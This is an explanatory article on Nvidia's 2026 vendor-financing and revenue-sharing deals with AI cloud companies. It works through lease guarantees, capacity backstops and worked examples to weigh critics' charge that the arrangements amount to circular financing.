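# Nvidia's 2026 revenue-sharing GPU deals and the debate over circular AI financing

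## How AI cloud companies pay for chips, and what circular financing means

Nvidia is the American company that designs the graphics processing units (GPUs) on which much of the world's AI runs. Many of its customers have to borrow to buy them, and Nvidia now helps by buying shares in these companies, guaranteeing their leases and promising to rent their computing power. On 1 July 2026 it made AI cloud companies a general offer of a guaranteed minimum income in return for a share of their revenue. Critics call such help circular financing because the money or credit comes back to Nvidia as sales, and they compare it to the way telecom suppliers financed their own customers in the 1990s boom. Nvidia's managers answer that the demand is real. To judge between these views, one has to know how a young company pays for billions of dollars' worth of chips.

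### Two kinds of customer

The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that can pay for data centres out of their own cash flow. The five largest will spend over a trillion dollars on AI in 2025 and 2026 together, according to the *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks. That exceeds their free cash flow, so some have begun to issue debt. They borrow mainly in the corporate bond market, according to the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), so investors lend against the whole company.

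A neocloud, or AI cloud, is a company whose only business is buying AI chips, usually with borrowed money, and renting out the computing power to start-ups, research labs and enterprises. CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale are well-known examples. Dina (2026), in *Huang*, includes heavy borrowing in the definition of the word. Hyperscalers compete with neoclouds but also rent capacity from them when their own runs short.

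Neoclouds buy something close to whole computer systems from Nvidia, including GPUs, ordinary processors and the networking that connects them. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, finance chief Colette Kress put Nvidia's potential sales for each gigawatt of data-centre capacity, measured by power draw, at about $25 billion with its Blackwell generation of systems and $40 billion with the newer Vera Rubin. She expected neoclouds to end 2026 with eight gigawatts installed, up from about three a year earlier. Even at the Blackwell figure, the five extra gigawatts would amount to about $125 billion of Nvidia equipment, bought mostly by companies that few people had heard of five years ago.

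### Why lenders want one long contract

A lender to a neocloud can look to two things for repayment: the rent that the chips will earn, and the price they would fetch if the company failed. Both are hard to estimate. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, point out that GPU rentals are private bargains with few published prices, and that most banks still know little about what a cluster of GPUs costs to run or who will want to rent it. (Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells price data and advice to lenders, so it gains from this diagnosis. The borrowing costs they cite, though, come from actual loans and bonds.)

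Some neoclouds also sign 15-year leases on their buildings, while their customers' contracts last from hours to several years, according to CRE Daily's *Neocloud Tenants Spark Data Center Financing Concerns*. If GPU rental prices fall in year three, the neocloud still owes the landlord and the bank.

A long contract with a strong customer removes most of this worry. The industry calls a customer's contracted purchase of computing capacity "offtake". Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the chips. The lender can therefore stop studying GPU prices and judge whether the customer will stay solvent through the contract, which is much easier. The most common term is five years. Similarly, lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb say that buildings with hyperscalers as tenants are easier to underwrite, because these tenants have better credit, sign longer leases and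 move out less often.

The difference shows up in interest rates. CoreWeave's unsecured five-year bonds, backed only by the company's own promise to repay, yield about 10%, Nishball and colleagues report. On part of an $8.5 billion loan supported by Meta's commitment, CoreWeave paid 5.9%, less than one percentage point above Meta's own cost of borrowing. Lenders put up 70–80% of the price of the chips, so the interest rate strongly affects profit. In the SemiAnalysis model, a rise in the cost of funds from 5.62% to 10% cuts a neocloud's pre-tax margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. The 10% rate is for a top neocloud, and a smaller one with a shorter record would pay more.

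A long contract is not enough to persuade a bank to lend. Nvidia said when it announced the July offer that even long-term commitments had not enabled emerging AI companies to get financing for computing. If a start-up has eighteen months of cash, a lender can count on only about eighteen months of payments from its five-year contract. Many such customers don't want five-year contracts either. Inference providers, which run finished models for others, refuse to sign for longer than one year, according to Nishball and colleagues.

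So a new neocloud can struggle to get started, because each party it needs wants to see others in place first. Lenders want a creditworthy customer, and the customer wants to see that the neocloud has enough equity to put down deposits on equipment. Equity investors and the data centre's landlord want to see both the customer and the lender. Some neoclouds have demanded up to 100% of a customer's rent in advance, which they could use to buy the chips without a lender. This works only while computing is scarce enough for customers to accept those terms.

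PYMNTS's *How $100 Million CFOs Are Setting Their Neocloud Budgets* describes borrowing against a contract as common across capital-intensive industries, where predictable income makes loans cheaper. A neocloud without a strong customer needs another company to stand in for one. This is a form of credit support, which is any promise by a stronger company that makes lenders or landlords willing to deal with a weaker one.

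The US Federal Reserve took its first close look at the AI buildout in November 2026. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that seven companies, including Nvidia, have more than $1 trillion of signed leases that have yet to start and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees of equipment's future value. Little of this counts as debt on the companies' balance sheets. The Fed warns that the figures are undiscounted and not directly comparable with debt, and much of the money buys computing for the seven companies' own use.

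### When the supporter is also the seller

Vendor financing is when a seller helps customers buy its goods through loans, guarantees, investments or long payment terms. Chip makers have reasons to offer it besides making the next sale. According to McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves*, they deliberately helped neoclouds get started to spread their own revenue and make buyers compete with one another, and they sometimes became the neoclouds' customers themselves.

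These forms of financing are nearly interchangeable for the customer, who gets the chips under each of them, but they differ in when the seller pays out cash and what would have to go wrong for it to lose money.

| Form of support | When the seller pays out cash | What causes it a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | At the start | The customer fails to repay |
| Equity investment | At the start | The shares lose value |
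| Lease guarantee | Only if the tenant defaults | The tenant defaults, and no new tenant will pay as much |
| Purchase of capacity | Month by month over the contract | The seller can neither use the capacity nor re-rent it for what it pays |
| Extended payment terms | Nothing to the customer, but the seller pays its own suppliers long before the customer pays | The customer fails before settling the bill |
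| Residual-value guarantee | Only if used chips fetch less than the promised price | The chips lose value faster than expected |

Nvidia uses most of these, but Kress told analysts on the August call, "We're not making loans." Nvidia's lease guarantees cover a data centre's land, power and shell (the building without the computers), and Jon Peddie Research quotes Kress's written commentary as saying that they apply in case of default. When Nvidia agrees to buy capacity, it may commit to pay for a set amount from the first day, or it may give a backstop, which is a promise to buy only what the cloud company fails to sell to others. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said Nvidia may support up to 25% of residual value on some projects.

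Extended payment terms are the least dramatic of these arrangements. Nvidia's average wait for payment had risen to 60 days by July 2026, which Kress attributed to large orders from certain investment-grade customers, meaning buyers that lenders already trust to repay.

### A hundred dollars around the circle

Suppose a hypothetical cloud company needs $100 of chips and has no money. Nvidia's gross margin in the quarter to July 2026 was 75%, so chips that sell for $100 cost it $25 to make. This example ignores tax, interest and overheads. It also assumes that Nvidia pays a fair price for a minority stake in the company, so that Nvidia's accountants can record the investment and the sale as separate transactions.

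Nvidia pays $100 for the shares, and the cloud company sends the $100 back for chips. Because Nvidia spends $25 making the chips, it ends up with $25 less cash than it started with. Its accounts look healthier, with revenue of $100, a cost of $25, gross profit of $75 and shares worth $100 on the balance sheet, even though nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything yet.

If customers rent the chips, their payments cover the electricity and staff and leave a profit. The shares rise, and Nvidia sells them for $120, ending $95 ahead. If no customers come, the chips sit idle, the shares become worthless, and Nvidia writes off its $100 investment. The $100 of revenue stays in the results for the year of the chip sale, while the loss appears later, under investments. Over both years, Nvidia loses the $25 it spent making the chips, so it has in effect given them away.

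Instead of investing, Nvidia could guarantee a loan. A bank lends the cloud company $100, and Nvidia promises to repay the bank if the cloud company cannot. (Nvidia's actual guarantees cover leases and capacity, but a loan keeps the sums simple.) Nvidia gives the cloud company no cash at the start and holds no shares in it. The cloud company spends the $100 on Nvidia's chips, which cost $25 to make, so Nvidia has $75 left. If the cloud company attracts customers, their rent repays the bank, the guarantee lapses and Nvidia keeps the $75. If it doesn't, Nvidia pays the bank $100 and loses $25 overall.

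| | Investment, customers come | Investment, no customers | Guarantee, customers come | Guarantee, no customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue at the sale | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Cost of the chips | $25 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Nvidia's cash after the sale | −$25 | −$25 | +$75 | +$75 |
| What Nvidia holds or owes then | Shares at $100 | Shares at $100 | May owe $100 | May owe $100 |
| Later cash | +$120 | $0 | $0 | −$100 |
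| Cash in the end | +$95 | −$25 | +$75 | −$25 |

The two failures cost Nvidia the same amount, but the guarantee makes the deal look different at the start. Nvidia has the cash and has reported the sale, while the $100 it might have to pay appears mostly in the notes to its accounts.

A high margin also makes partial guarantees tempting. At a 75% margin, the seller loses nothing on a total failure if it has guaranteed no more than $75 for every $100 of chips. If Nvidia guarantees only $60 of the $100 loan, a total failure still leaves it $15 ahead, while the bank loses $40.

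The real risk is larger than this for two reasons. First, a guarantee can far exceed the price of the chips, because a lease guarantee covers land and buildings for many years. Second, the $25 loss assumes that Nvidia had chips to spare, but in August Kress described the company's growth outlook as limited by supply. If another buyer was waiting with $100 in cash, sending the chips to a customer that fails costs Nvidia that whole sale. However, chips seldom become worthless suddenly, and Nvidia argues that it can redeploy them to other customers. That helps if one customer fails, but much less if they all fail together because nobody wants the computing.

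An ordinary investor presses a young company to spend as little as it can on equipment. An investor that also supplies the equipment has less reason to do so. In the invented example, an outside investor would lose $100, while Nvidia loses $25. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), which discusses hyperscalers that invest in AI labs, argues that this discipline vanishes entirely when the investor is also the supplier. That seems too strong, because Nvidia still has $25 to lose.

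### Who pays in the end

The Fed defines circular financing more broadly than the BIS does. In its annual report, the BIS describes chip makers and hyperscalers that take equity stakes in AI labs or neoclouds, which then commit to buying chips or computing power for years ahead. It contrasts this with arm's-length financing, which has no such loop. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, an account of the Fed's November report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that GPU makers often guarantee the residual value of chips used as collateral, and that these guarantees and equity stakes together produce a circular dynamic. On that reading, credit can make financing circular even if no cash circulates, as in the second half of the example.

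In all four columns of the table, Nvidia sells the same chips and reports the same revenue, and the financing is equally circular. The good and bad outcomes differ only in whether someone outside the arrangement eventually pays for the computing. The circularity is harmful if nobody does, because Nvidia has then in effect bought its own chips. If outsiders do pay, Nvidia's support only covered the time until real demand could pay for the sales.

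Nvidia responds that outsiders do pay. In a post about its plans to bring in money from large investment firms, it lists AI labs, start-ups, enterprises and countries as the source of demand and stresses that the financial institutions assess each project independently. But a lender's independent assessment is evidence of demand only to the extent that the lender would lose money if demand failed. Nishball and colleagues report that lenders considering Nvidia-backed loans start from the usual hyperscaler deal and replace the hyperscaler's credit rating with Nvidia's. Lenders who do this are mainly checking that Nvidia can pay, so their approval is weaker evidence of demand than it seems.

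It is also not always obvious which customers are outside the circle. The European Central Bank warns in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge". A start-up that rents GPUs with a venture fund's money is an outside customer for as long as the fund keeps backing it, but one that rents them with Nvidia's money is part of the circle. Kress told analysts in August that venture capital funding for AI had passed $400 billion in the first half of 2026 and that roughly 70% of such funding goes on computing. By her count, Nvidia had put nearly $50 billion into the leading AI labs.

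## CoreWeave and Lambda: Nvidia as investor, supplier and customer

By April 2023, three years before it made a general offer to the industry, Nvidia was CoreWeave's supplier, shareholder and customer. CoreWeave, which had only three data centres in 2022, spent about $100 million on Nvidia's newest GPUs that summer. In April 2023 Nvidia invested $100 million in CoreWeave, and the two companies signed a standing contract under which Nvidia can order cloud computing from CoreWeave.

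### Shares, chips and rent

By the middle of 2025 Nvidia held 24.3 million CoreWeave shares, worth almost $4 billion. On 23 January 2026 it bought another 22.9 million from CoreWeave at $87.20 a share, for $2 billion in cash. After the purchase it owned 10.7% of the Class A shares but had only 3.3% of the votes, because CoreWeave's founders hold a second class of shares with ten votes each.

Nvidia matters far more to CoreWeave as a supplier than as a voting shareholder. Every GPU in CoreWeave's data centres comes from Nvidia. CoreWeave attributes this to its customers' contracts. If that is right, it would probably buy Nvidia's chips even if Nvidia owned none of its shares. But without Nvidia's money and name, CoreWeave might have been able to afford fewer chips.

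It is also hard to tell how much of CoreWeave's spending reaches Nvidia. Nvidia accounted for only 17% of CoreWeave's purchases from suppliers in 2025, probably because CoreWeave also buys Nvidia chips through server makers. According to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its May quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), indirect customers, including AI clouds, mostly buy through system integrators and distributors.

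Nvidia was a real customer of CoreWeave, but far from an indispensable one. It paid CoreWeave $326.3 million for cloud services in 2025 and $59.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. In that quarter Jane Street, a trading firm that also owns CoreWeave shares, paid $220.6 million, nearly four times as much.

### The promise to buy what CoreWeave cannot sell

Nvidia and CoreWeave agreed a new order with an initial value of $6.3 billion on 9 September 2025, and CoreWeave disclosed it in an SEC filing six days later. Until 13 April 2032, Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers leave unused, according to Particle.news' *CoreWeave Rallies on $6.3 Billion Nvidia Backstop for Unsold Cloud Capacity*.

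Under this backstop, Nvidia owes CoreWeave money whenever GPUs covered by the promise go unrented, even if CoreWeave has not missed a payment to anyone. If the promise covers 1,000 GPUs and customers rent 900, Nvidia owes rent on the other 100. If CoreWeave then finds a customer for 60 of those, Nvidia owes rent on 40.

The $6.3 billion is therefore a poor guide to what Nvidia will spend. Spread evenly over the term, it would come to about $240 million a quarter, but Nvidia's total payments to CoreWeave in early 2026 were only one-fourth of that. Either CoreWeave had sold most of the capacity to others, or some of it was not yet running. If demand for computing fell sharply, Nvidia would owe the most when its own chip sales were weakest.

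Nvidia's promise reduces the risk CoreWeave takes by signing leases that last longer than its customer contracts. If a customer leaves in 2029, Nvidia pays until another one arrives. CoreWeave's shares rose 5% to 8% on the day of the disclosure, and Deutsche Bank put them on a list of short-term buying ideas. According to Particle.news, Barclays saw the deal as a way for Nvidia to expand beyond its largest customers. That is plausible, since hyperscalers still accounted for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the spring of 2026.

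Lenders' reaction is harder to judge. In the same month, they agreed to add up to $3 billion to one of CoreWeave's loan facilities at 4.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark interest rate. CoreWeave paid between 6 and 13 points above SOFR on the older part of that facility, depending on the credit rating of the customer whose contract the loan financed. The new loan was clearly cheaper, but lenders might have lowered the rate even without Nvidia, because CoreWeave had listed its shares in March 2025 and had a longer record of repaying its debts.

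Nvidia had similar terms with cloud companies other than CoreWeave. In November 2025 it reported $26 billion of multi-year commitments to buy cloud services, and said these would shrink if the cloud companies sold some of the capacity to others.

### Lambda rents the chips back

Nvidia went further with Lambda, a smaller cloud company in which it also held shares, and rented the capacity outright. Citing a person with direct knowledge of the deals, Mascarenhas and Gardizy reported in *Nvidia to Pay $1.5 Billion to Rent Back Its Own Chips* that Nvidia agreed in the summer of 2025 to rent 10,000 of its own chips from Lambda for $1.3 billion over four years. They reported that it also agreed, in a separate deal, to rent another 8,000 for $200 million over an unspecified period.

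The larger deal works out to $130,000 per chip, or about $3.70 for each hour of the rental. The smaller one works out to $25,000 per chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia signs $1.5 billion deal with cloud startup Lambda* suggests that these are older or less powerful models, though a shorter rental would also explain the lower price. RCR Wireless' *Nvidia strikes $1.5B deal to lease back GPUs from Lambda* refers to 18,000 servers instead of chips, which is probably a mistake. AI servers commonly hold eight GPUs each, which would put the larger deal at less than 50 cents per GPU-hour.

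Nvidia probably rents its own chips from Lambda partly because it needs finished data centres with power and cooling, which are harder for it to get than chips. RCR Wireless attributes the rental to the chip shortage, but that can't be the full explanation, since Nvidia decides who gets its chips and could keep some for itself. By April 2026 it had signed leases that had yet to begin, with $32.4 billion of future payments, mainly for data centres for its own research and development.

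Lambda could show banks the four-year contract as a purchase commitment backed by Nvidia's credit. It could also show the contract to investors, since it was preparing to go public and Nvidia had just become its largest customer. A careful investor would notice that Nvidia was also a shareholder and Lambda's most important supplier, and would ask whether Nvidia meant to renew in 2029.

The timing also suits Nvidia's accounts, because Nvidia records the revenue when it sells a chip but records the cost of renting it back over the following years.

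### Two billion dollars at a time

In 2026 Nvidia's investments in neoclouds became larger and more similar to one another. At the end of 2024 it held about $33 million of shares in Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, according to Quartz. On 11 March 2026 it announced a $2 billion investment in the company. The $2 billion went into prefunded warrants, according to Morgan Lewis (2026), the law firm that advised Nebius. These warrants let Nvidia pay for shares now and receive them later for almost no additional money.

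Nebius spent $2.1 billion on equipment and other capital investment in the last quarter of 2025, when its revenue was $227.7 million, according to The Next Web (2026). Nvidia's $2 billion would cover about three months of spending at that pace. But if lenders put up 70–80% of the price of the chips, $2 billion of equity can support purchases of roughly $7 billion to $10 billion.

Nvidia's name was also valuable to Nebius. Nebius's shares rose about 16% that day, taking its market value to around $28 billion. The gain of nearly $4 billion was about twice what Nvidia had invested. A higher share price lets a company raise more money from other investors while giving up less ownership.

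The deal with IREN, a data-centre operator, had a similar headline value but did not commit Nvidia to invest. Nvidia (2026) announced on 7 May that it had received a five-year right to buy up to 30 million IREN shares at $70 each. IREN gets the $2.1 billion only if Nvidia uses that right, which would make little sense unless the shares trade above $70. Capacity's *Nvidia takes $2.1bn stake option in IREN* (2026) describes a separate five-year contract for IREN to supply $3.4 billion of cloud services for Nvidia's internal AI and research work. IREN could show that contract to a lender straight away. It resembles the Lambda arrangement but is more than twice the size.

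| Date | Company | Amount | Commercial terms alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | CoreWeave | $2 billion in cash for shares at $87.20 | Plans for more than 5 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 |
| 11 March 2026 | Nebius | $2 billion for prefunded warrants | Plans for more than 5 gigawatts of Nvidia systems by the end of 2030 |
| 7 May 2026 | IREN | Right to invest up to $2.1 billion at $70 a share | Plans for up to 5 gigawatts; Nvidia rents $3.4 billion of cloud services over five years |

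The CoreWeave target comes from Nvidia's February results announcement, and the Nebius target from Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion in Nebius for New Data Center Deal* (2026). On Kress's estimates of potential sales per gigawatt, five gigawatts would mean $125 billion to $200 billion of Nvidia equipment for each company. Compared with those potential sales, $2 billion is a small price for a closer relationship. However, these targets are not orders for five gigawatts of chips by any of the three companies.

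At the same time, Nvidia was seeking deals with AI laboratories, though its $100 billion deal with OpenAI was still unsigned in December 2025 (Roytburg, 2025, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*).

### Lease guarantees paid for in warrants

Nvidia also helped neoclouds rent buildings. In the quarter to 26 October 2025, it guaranteed the lease of a partner it did not name, the first such guarantee in this run of deals. Nvidia could owe at most $860 million, and that maximum falls as the partner pays rent over five years. In return, the partner gave Nvidia warrants, which are rights to buy the partner's shares at a set price.

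Nvidia has several protections against a loss if the partner defaults and the landlord makes a claim. The partner had put $470 million in escrow and signed a contract to sell the data centre's computing capacity, which should bring in money for the rent. If both fall short, Nvidia can take over the lease and either use the building or sublet it.

By the end of January 2026 the guarantees had grown to $3.5 billion, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in Nvidia's annual report. Much of the later coverage dates this figure to May, but Nvidia had disclosed it by 25 February, when The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) drew attention to the company's support for partners. The May report added that Nvidia gave all the guarantees in exchange for warrants, that the guarantees run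 for five to seven years, and that the partners had $712 million in escrow.

Those numbers imply that Nvidia settled for much less protection as it went along. The escrow covered 55% of the first guarantee but only 20% of the total by April. Put differently, Nvidia took on $2.64 billion of additional exposure and got about $240 million of additional escrow, or nine cents on the dollar. (The true figure is somewhat higher if the first partner had already taken some of its deposit back.)

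Warrants are also an odd fee for this kind of insurance. Nvidia can buy the tenant's shares cheaply if the tenant prospers, and will have paid nothing on the lease. But if the tenant fails, the warrants become worthless just when the landlord asks Nvidia for the rent. A bank that charged cash for the same guarantee would at least keep the fees.

Such help is a form of vendor financing. Nvidia's stated reason for it is that less-capitalised companies may struggle to finance large projects, which could delay or reduce their purchases.

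### What critics said, and Nvidia's answer

The criticism illustrated by the hundred-dollar example applies to all these deals, and The Next Web reported that critics were asking whether such investments show real conviction or are a way of managing demand. The 2025 deals with CoreWeave and Lambda are open to a further objection, because Nvidia was also paying, or promising to pay, for computing done on its own chips. A lender who sees healthy demand in such a neocloud's contracts may be seeing demand that comes partly from Nvidia.

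Nvidia answered in September 2025 that the CoreWeave agreement guarantees AI computing capacity will be in place when needed, according to Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). Nvidia's own needs don't explain the agreement very well, because a company that needs computing capacity reserves it. Under the backstop, Nvidia gets only the capacity that other customers don't buy, so it gets the most when computing is plentiful and none when it is scarce.

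The answer makes more sense if the capacity is for the industry. Data centres take years to build, and CoreWeave can start sooner if Nvidia carries the risk that customers arrive late. On that reading, Nvidia and its critics both think the promise causes CoreWeave to build, and buy chips for, capacity it might otherwise have put off, but they disagree about whether the customers will come.

The Lambda and IREN deals are easier for Nvidia to defend. Nvidia spent $6.3 billion on research and development in the quarter to April 2026, and some of that work needs a lot of computing. If it would have rented the machines from someone anyway, it is simply buying from a customer. In November 2025 Nvidia expected to use its rented capacity both for research and for DGX Cloud, its own cloud service. By May 2026 it said the main use would be research. Outsiders cannot check whether it would have rented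 as much, at the same price, from companies whose success did not help its chip sales.

### No share of the rent

Nvidia negotiated with each company separately, so there was no standard program for the next neocloud to apply to. One deal involved shares, another prefunded warrants, and a third an option and a rental contract. A bank that had studied the CoreWeave backstop for months would have had to start its analysis again for Lambda.

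Nvidia's rewards were also only loosely connected to the risks it took. Under the backstop, it pays when CoreWeave's GPUs go unrented but earns nothing from it when customers rent them all at high prices. It benefits from selling more chips and from its shares in CoreWeave. It owns just under 9% of the company, counting both classes of shares, so most of any increase in CoreWeave's value goes to other shareholders.

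Nvidia recorded $15.9 billion of net gains on all its equity holdings, including those in neoclouds, in the quarter to April 2026. This was 23% of its pre-tax profit. Most of the gain came from a rise in the value of shares it still held, so a fall in share prices could reverse it even if every GPU stayed rented.

CoreWeave had already offered another investor a deal closer to a share of its rental revenue. In August 2024, a fund run by Magnetar, an investment firm and CoreWeave's largest outside shareholder, paid a refundable deposit of about $230 million to secure computing at a fixed hourly rate for the start-ups it backs. If the start-ups don't use all of it, CoreWeave and the fund can agree to rent the rest to other customers and split the profit on anything those customers pay above that rate.

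## The July 2026 offer: a guaranteed minimum in return for a share of revenue

On 1 July 2026 Nvidia turned these one-off arrangements into a general offer, proposing a "revenue-sharing and credit-support model" in a post addressed to AI cloud companies. Under this model, a cloud company buys Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia earns its standard product revenue plus a share of the cloud revenue from the capacity Nvidia supports. Sharon AI and Firmus were among the first to take part, and Nvidia told anyone who wanted to rent computing to contact them.

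Nvidia did not say in the post what the credit support consisted of. Within two days, The Information reported that Nvidia was promising to rent, at a guaranteed rate, any GPUs the cloud companies could not rent to others. According to that report, which Parekh quotes at length in *AI*, some people at Nvidia call the program the AI Compute Partnership. A spokesperson confirmed that the program existed, and Kress described it on Nvidia's 26 August earnings call.

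Cloud companies pay the full cost of the chips, mostly with borrowed money, and Nvidia also receives a share of their revenue. "We get paid twice," Kress told analysts. Some early coverage was wrong about this, including TNW's *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (2026), which described the companies as sharing revenue "rather than paying the full cost upfront".

### From the chip order to the revenue share

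A deal goes roughly like this:

1. A cloud company plans a data centre and orders Nvidia systems for it. It has enough equity to put down deposits but needs a loan for most of the bill.
2. Nvidia makes a take-or-pay commitment on part of the site's capacity. The commitment typically lasts six years, at hourly prices that the two companies agree in advance and that vary from year to year, according to Nishball and colleagues. This sets the revenue floor.
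3. The cloud company takes Nvidia's promise to independent lenders, who work out how much it could repay if it earned only the floor. Nvidia's commitments take effect only once the companies obtain further financing, as Kress, by then interim chief executive, said in November, according to DoNews' *英伟达：与新云协议相关的承诺总额为320亿美元*.
4. The cloud company buys the systems, and Nvidia records the sale.
5. Customers rent the computing, for a week or for three years. What they use reduces what Nvidia owes.
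6. If revenue exceeds the floor, Nvidia takes a share of the excess.

Nvidia's commitment, which it calls take-or-pay, is in practice a backstop like CoreWeave's with a revenue share added. Nvidia (2026) disclosed in its August quarterly report that the cloud companies can unilaterally stop serving it and sell to others at better rates, so it can't count on getting the capacity.

The promise helps a borrower more than Nvidia's earlier lease guarantees did. A data-centre executive told The Information that if Nvidia backs only the lease on the building, "then you're still stuck with, 'How do you finance the GPUs?'" Guaranteed income from the GPUs reassures both the bank that lends for the chips and the landlord, because the same income covers the building's rent.

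AMD, Nvidia's rival in GPUs, began promising to rent back its own chips in 2025, before Nvidia did, Nishball and colleagues report. If Amazon's and Oracle's cloud businesses, Crusoe and others bought more AMD GPUs, AMD would rent back much of the computing capacity they could not sell and use it for its own software development. Nvidia's offer adds a claim on the cloud company's revenue.

### What Nvidia gains or pays each year

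Let R be the revenue that outside customers bring in during a year, F the revenue floor and s Nvidia's share. Leaving aside the chip sale, the simplest reading of the deal is:

- If R is above F, Nvidia receives s × (R − F).
- If R is below F, Nvidia pays F − R.

Nvidia gets a fraction of each dollar of revenue above the floor and pays the full amount of any shortfall below it. With a 20% share, Nvidia needs $5 of revenue above the floor to earn as much as it would lose on a $1 shortfall. The State of AI's *Nvidia to Take a Cut of Some Customers' Sales* (2026) compares the promise to a put option, which gives its holder the right to sell something at a set price even if the market price has fallen. The cloud company holds the option and pays for it with part of its revenue in good years.

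A hypothetical company has 40,000 GPUs, which can provide 350.4 million GPU-hours a year (40,000 × 8,760). Nvidia guarantees it $3 an hour on 40% of the GPUs, or 16,000, so the guaranteed minimum is about $420 million a year. Nvidia's share of revenue is 20%.

In a good year, customers rent every GPU at an average of $3.42 an hour. Revenue is $1.2 billion, which is $780 million above the floor, and Nvidia receives about $156 million. In a bad year, they rent only a quarter of the GPUs at the same price. Revenue is $300 million, and Nvidia pays about $120 million.

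These calculations count revenue from the whole site, which would fit Kress's description on the call. In the July post, however, Nvidia limited its share to revenue on "the supported capacity", which changes the results considerably. Suppose customers use the supported and unsupported GPUs in equal proportion. In the good year, the 16,000 supported GPUs bring in $480 million, $60 million above the floor, so Nvidia receives $12 million. In the bad year, they bring in $120 million, and Nvidia pays $300 million.

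A contract could also measure the shortfall in unsold hours instead of dollars. This method seems more likely because The Information reported a guaranteed rate for unsold capacity, and Nvidia's filing describes commitments that shrink as customers use the capacity. In the bad year, Nvidia would owe $3 an hour for each of the 12,000 supported GPUs that nobody rented, or $315 million. It would receive about $3 million as its share of the rent on the other 4,000.

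| How the contract counts | Good year: customers rent every GPU | Bad year: customers rent a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the whole site | Nvidia receives $156 million | Nvidia pays $120 million |
| Revenue from supported GPUs only | Nvidia receives $12 million | Nvidia pays $300 million |
| Unsold hours on supported GPUs | Nvidia receives $12 million | Nvidia pays $312 million and can use 12,000 GPUs |

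Nvidia loses nothing on those 12,000 GPUs if its researchers needed the computing anyway and would have paid $3 an hour for it elsewhere. But if the GPUs are idle because computing is plentiful, Nvidia could probably have rented the same machines for much less.

The two ways of measuring a shortfall can also produce different results when the cloud company is doing reasonably well. Suppose customers rent only half of the supported GPUs but pay $6 an hour for them. Revenue from the supported GPUs is exactly $420 million, so neither side owes anything under a floor in dollars. Under a promise to pay for unsold hours, Nvidia owes $210 million for the idle half and receives $42 million as its share of the high rents on the rented half.

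The accounting period also matters. Suppose the invented company has one good year and one bad one. If the contract settles each year separately on whole-site revenue, Nvidia receives $156 million and then pays $120 million, which leaves it $36 million ahead. If the contract adds the two years together, revenue of $1.5 billion exceeds the combined floor of $841 million, so Nvidia pays nothing and receives $132 million.

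### Prices, and a share that shrinks

Nishball and colleagues give an example with prices closer to the market of July 2026. A customer rents a GB300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, for a year or less at $6.75 an hour. Nvidia's floor for the first year is $3.68, so $3.07 of the rent is above it. With a 40% share, Nvidia takes $1.23 and the cloud company keeps $5.52.

Nvidia's 40% share applies only to revenue above the floor, so over the six years of their example, Nvidia takes about 18% of revenue on average. Both the rent and the floor fall as the chips age, and the floor averages $2.36 an hour. They consider that floor low and expect most cloud companies to negotiate a higher one.

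Nvidia's share of revenue also shrinks over the life of the contract, according to The State of AI's summary of The Information's report. If the share in the invented example fell from 20% to 10% by the last year, Nvidia would receive $78 million from a good year instead of $156 million. Nvidia would therefore earn most of its reward early, while the chips are new and rents are high. As the chips age, they have to compete with newer ones, so unless the guaranteed minimum falls at least as fast as market rents, Nvidia carries more risk for a smaller reward as the contract goes on.

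### Compared with the chip sale

How much the revenue share matters to Nvidia depends on its size relative to the equipment sale. Nishball and colleagues put a planned site with 40,000 GB300s at 72 megawatts. At Kress's estimate of $25 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell, Nvidia would sell the hypothetical company about $1.8 billion of equipment.

Newer systems cost more. Kress estimated in Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* that about 1.5 million GPUs for a planned campus in Ohio could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. That is $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, including the equipment around it, so 40,000 GPUs would sell for $4 billion to $5.3 billion.

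Assuming the lower estimate and a 75% gross margin, Nvidia earns $1.35 billion of gross profit from the sale immediately. Over six good years, the revenue share would add about $940 million (more than two-thirds of that profit) if the contract counted revenue from the whole site, but only about $70 million (about 5%) if it counted revenue from the supported GPUs alone. Nvidia hasn't published which revenue counts.

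Nvidia could lose more than the 40% coverage suggests. The floor totals $2.5 billion over six years, which is more than the price of all 40,000 GPUs, because the rent on the supported 40% also has to cover electricity, staff, the building and interest. If nobody rented the supported GPUs for six years and Nvidia had no use for them, it would lose its whole profit on the sale and almost $1.2 billion more. That would take a very long collapse in demand, during which Nvidia's own researchers also needed no extra computing.

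### How the floor becomes a loan

Banks base the size of a loan mainly on the debt service coverage ratio, the cash a project generates divided by the interest and principal due in the same period. For these deals, they calculate the ratio as if the cloud company were drawing on Nvidia's guarantee. Nishball and colleagues report that banks want a ratio of at least 1.3, particularly in the first few years.

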